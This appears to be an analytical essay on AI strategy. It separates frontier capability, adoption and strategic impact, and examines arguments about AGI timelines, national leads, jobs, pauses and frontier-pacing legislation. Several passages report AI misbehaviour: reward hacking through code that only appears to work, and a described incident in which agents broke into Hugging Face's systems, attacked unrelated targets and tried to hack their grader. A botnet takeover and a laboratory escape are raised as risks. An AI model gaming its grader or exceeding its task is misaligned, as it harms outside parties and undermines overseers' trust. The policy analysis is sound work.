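
Artificial tasks can also strengthen misbehaviour. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward in even one of them can do this. A faulty environment can reward a model for writing code that only appears to work, whereas a customer who receives that code may complain.

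Even where developers need to learn from real use, they may not need much of it. Larsen and Dean assume in their example that only 2 per cent of the computing power used to serve customers produces training material. After a hundred hospitals have reported the same mistake, a developer learns little from the next hundred reports, although the revenue from those hospitals is worth just as much. The variety of users probably matters more for learning than their number, so a developer could get much of the benefit from trials in a few hospitals, law firms and factories long before most such organisations had adopted AI.

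## Which curve each strategic argument depends on

Many arguments about AI strategy use evidence about one curve to draw a conclusion about another. This can be legitimate because the curves affect each other, but it requires a premise about how they are connected, which people often leave out. Stating that premise makes six common arguments easier to judge.

### Weak growth as a sign of weak AI

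Some people argue that AGI must be far off because economic growth has barely moved. Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar but more careful argument. He reasons that firms still pay people for work AI seems able to do, so the models must lack something, but he concludes only that AGI isn't here yet.

The argument infers capability from economic impact, so it works only if capability affects growth quickly. If AI takes five years to affect output, growth in late 2026 reflects the models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Even with no delay, flat growth would be evidence only about today's systems. Concluding that AGI is far off also requires assuming that the systems built in the last few years before AGI would noticeably raise growth. Yudkowsky's forecast of near-normal growth until the end contradicts that assumption.

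The argument also depends on how much AGI would affect growth. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes people who think AGI will only sustain growth of 2 per cent for a little longer, or add half a percentage point. They can't treat flat growth as evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they expect growth to look much the same with or without AGI.

A narrower version of the argument still holds if the evidence comes from willing users instead of national accounts. METR's trials and Epoch AI's test of real work are better evidence of how far away AGI is than growth figures are.

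### How much a lead of months is worth

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines, and a nation three years behind it to medieval swordsmen. He imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on.

Real leads are much shorter than three years. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, reports Amodei's own view that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a three-year lead means time horizons 1,000 times as long, but a six-month lead means only about 3 times as long. The comparison with swordsmen therefore gives little support to the popular claim that a lead of months would be decisive.

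Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably give a country a decisive strategic advantage if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. To make even one century of progress in six months, the leader would have to advance physical technology at 200 times the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would make five years of progress before its rival had equally good AI. That would be a serious advantage, but armies often fight with equipment much more than five years old.

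The argument links frontier capability to strategic impact, but that link holds only if the company that owns the model lets its government use it, somebody turns the model's designs into working weapons, and the rival fails to steal the model, catch up or retaliate. These steps are shortest in espionage and cyberattack, where the output is information, so the argument is most plausible there.

People sometimes attribute effects to a lead in AI capability that don't depend on one. In a scenario published by Anthropic, Chinese companies match or overtake the American frontier. Authoritarian governments then shape the world's rules for AI, and the best models make automated repression possible on a large scale. But a government doesn't need better AI than America's to watch its own citizens. A model a year behind the frontier might be enough if the police use it everywhere. China's influence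 on the world's rules would also depend partly on how many other countries adopted Chinese systems.

### Office jobs and Amodei's timetable

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In his June 2026 essay, he gives no date but argues that workers may not recover as they did from earlier technologies, because AI can substitute for human thinking more generally and is changing the economy faster. He calls significant, lasting job loss "a decent possibility" and says he warns about it so that people can prevent it.

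His allowance for diffusion makes the date less certain. In June 2026 he thought powerful AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He had told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might then take one or two years to arrive, or at most five. Together, these estimates put the revenue between mid-2028 and mid-2033. If adoption took the full five years, his jobs forecast would be wrong even if he were right about the technology. But junior office work may not require anything as capable as his "country of geniuses", in which case displacement could start earlier.

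Adoption displaces workers only if firms use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people, rather than to produce more, and the people who lose their jobs struggle to find others. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment at firms that adopted coding tools or agents. That counts against large effects so far, but a firm could keep its headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners and more experienced staff. Comparing junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily and similar firms that don't would test Amodei's forecast more directly.

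He treats jobs as a curve that governments can move without making the models any less capable. He proposes wage insurance, which would cover part of the lost pay when somebody has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers to keep staff.

### Does gradual adoption give society time?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which they think will give institutions time to adjust. They are right about some harms. Job losses and AI mistakes in hospitals both grow with adoption, so if adoption is slow, people will see these problems while they are still small.

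Other harms require only a few users, or none outside the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a worry, not a measured estimate. Slow adoption in banks and hospitals would not prevent such an attack, and could make the damage worse if those organisations were also slow to adopt AI for defence.

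The conclusion that society will have time therefore also depends on the assumption that narrow use can't cause a catastrophe before defences have spread. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by recommending heavy investment in resilience, but society will have that time only if people follow the recommendation.

Slow impact gives a government more years to prepare, but it also removes much of the evidence that would persuade it to start. Amodei recalls that for several years AI looked to most policymakers like an ordinary consumer product, because they judged it by what it could do at the time. This made it hard to persuade them to act. Good rules were also hard to design, since nobody knew what form the dangers would take.

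### Pauses and later jumps

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because the compute overhang would be smaller. Opponents of a pause use the same reasoning when they expect capability to jump once training resumes on the chips that built up during the pause.

This argument is only about frontier capability, so separating the curves doesn't undermine it, but the size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the pause lasts two years and the stock of computing power keeps tripling every year, so that developers have nine times as much at the end. Suppose also that better algorithms would normally add a sixfold gain each year, so that effective compute would normally grow 18-fold a year.

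| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Progress recovered | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms | None | None | 24 months |
| Chips only | 9-fold | 9 months | 15 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 324-fold | 24 months | None |

In the middle row, the pause still gains more than a year but ends with an unusually abrupt jump. In the last row, everyone has two more years to study the existing models, but then all the missing progress arrives at once. The table leaves out the effect on investment. If investors expected a long pause, they might buy fewer chips, and the jump would be smaller. Regulators could also make it smaller by letting training grow back in stages.

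The word "overhang" is ambiguous here. A pause would probably shrink the overhang that OpenAI and Mollick write about, because customers would have two years to learn to use the models they already had. Someone who says that a pause builds up an overhang must therefore mean spare hardware or unused algorithms, and evidence that office workers make poor use of ChatGPT is irrelevant to that claim.

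### Winning by spreading AI

Jeffrey Ding's history of general-purpose technologies supports a different strategy, because it suggests that a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model. As a rough illustration, suppose country A has the frontier model, which raises productivity by 50 per cent wherever people use it, and uses it in 20 per cent of its work. Country B's models are a year behind and raise productivity by only 30 per cent, but B uses them in 60 per cent of its work. Overall productivity then rises by 10 per cent in A and 18 per cent in B. At these rates of use, A would come out ahead only if its model raised productivity by more than 90 per cent.

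B's strategy works because it can get models that are nearly as good. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best models in early 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, so most countries can do the same for now. But a country that builds its economy on somebody else's closed model can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. If developers also hold back their strongest models for security reasons, followers may have to wait much longer than four months.

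The conclusion that B *wins* also assumes that the contest is long and that A doesn't use its short lead to cripple B first.

Exporting American AI and using it widely at home are separate policies, though they sound similar. Amodei criticises the proposal to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" because he thinks it treats AI as a matter of trade, when its importance will be closer to that of nuclear weapons. One could accept this objection to exports and still think Ding is right about using AI widely at home.

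### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei argues in his September essay that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. His second is the Hugging Face incident. He calls the policy *pacing* and distinguishes it from stopping, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

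The plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators get access to each company similar to what employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

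Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on the gap between frontier capability and safety research, and it would be just as strong if no firm outside the AI industry had adopted AI. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models do show the relevant faults, so he thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

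In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) looks instead at the gap, or overhang, between capability and use. He accepts that the proposal is sincere but rejects the fears behind it, and points out that slower progress would also be convenient for the laboratories. Their models have improved so fast that overhangs have formed, and a slower pace would let those overhangs shrink.

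Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If capability grows tenfold a year and customers are a year behind, the frontier is ten times ahead of them. If growth slows to fourfold and the lag stays the same, the frontier is only four times ahead. A laboratory could then earn more from models it has already paid to develop. Hua found that newer models barely increased the amount of work developers got merged, which also suggests that customers still have plenty to gain from existing models. However, Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from Claude Code rose only after a better model came out, which suggests that further gains depend on better models.

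It is less clear that the laboratories would be the ones to profit. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Thompson used to think Anthropic and OpenAI would earn high profits because they build the model and the harness together. He is now less sure, partly because he has built a harness himself and partly because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft runs many companies' models in its own harness. If customers' software can work with any model, slower progress at the frontier gives Microsoft time to catch up too.

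A laboratory that slowed down alone would also lose customers to its rivals. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to avoid this, and wants to hold China back with controls on chips, remote access to data centres and *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). Without such measures, Chinese open-weight developers might quickly close a four-month gap.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The leading company does have the most to gain from a rule that preserves the current order. But Amodei also wants binding law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

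### Anthropic's own delays

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Some of its measures act on different curves. Delaying the first stage of training its next model slows the growth of frontier capability. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), which lengthens the release lag but lets staff keep using the models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

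The third measure restricts one kind of internal deployment. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help make later models more capable. Staff can use it for safety and security work in the meantime. According to Parekh, Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Staff can still use the old model during such a wait, so how much progress slows depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 13 weeks. Compared with unaided human work, research in the first row below is 1.8 times as fast with the old model and twice as fast with the new one. The second row assumes a much stronger feedback loop.

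| Research speed with old and new model | Progress lost to a 14-day wait | Progress lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 2 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 5 and 10 | 8% | 49% |

At roughly today's pace, Anthropic loses very little by following its 14-day rule. The rule would begin to matter if each model were a much better researcher than the last, which is the situation it is meant for.

Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), by about 8 per cent in early trading according to Parekh. The rise is only weak evidence for Thompson's claim that a slower pace suits the laboratories, because investors learned of several measures on the same day and may have been relieved that no accident had caused the delay.

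### Which curve a law would slow

In June, Amodei wanted governments to be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model, an approach modelled on aviation regulation. By November, he also wanted them to be able to block training and internal use, and to limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Bills in Congress differ in a similar way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, could limit *capability growth*. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, in effect banning fully automated AI research. Government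 evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, they would be about 30 times as long by then. The overhang argument would also apply to a limit on the computing power used in training.

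Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a model is released. This suits dangers that come from customers, such as help with cyberattacks. It does much less about a developer using its own model to build the next one. It could even widen the gap between the models available to the developer's staff and those available to everyone else, including the people who defend other organisations' computers. It might also slow capability a little in the longer run by delaying revenue.

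*Rules on use* restrict neither capability nor release. None of the three frontier bills centres on them, but Amodei proposed two in June. One would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in law enforcement. The other would stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk and analysing it for surveillance. Such rules can stay the same as models improve, and they let people keep using a model for harmless work. They offer little protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory, since nobody has chosen to use it for a forbidden purpose.

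Governments can also speed a curve up. Amodei wants drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven or eight years, to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. He would slow progress at the frontier while speeding up the use of AI in medicine. These aims are compatible because they concern different curves.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the same centre to track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking would not slow anything directly, but a regulator could hardly enforce a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it there was.

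The prospects for all these bills are uncertain. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

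### Evidence that would test each argument

| Argument | Curve it depends on | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth has barely moved, so AGI is far off | Frontier capability | How well models do real work for willing users |
| A lead of months is decisive | Strategic impact | How fast the leader turns better models into working weapons or intelligence |
| AI will soon displace many office workers | Adoption and economic impact | Junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily and at similar firms that don't |
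| Gradual adoption gives society time | Adoption, and strategic impact from narrow use | Serious incidents involving few users or unreleased models, and the speed of repairs |
| A pause leads to a later jump | Frontier capability | Chip purchases and algorithmic progress while training is paused |
| Spreading AI matters more than the best model | Adoption and economic impact | Depth of use in each country, and how far behind its available models are |
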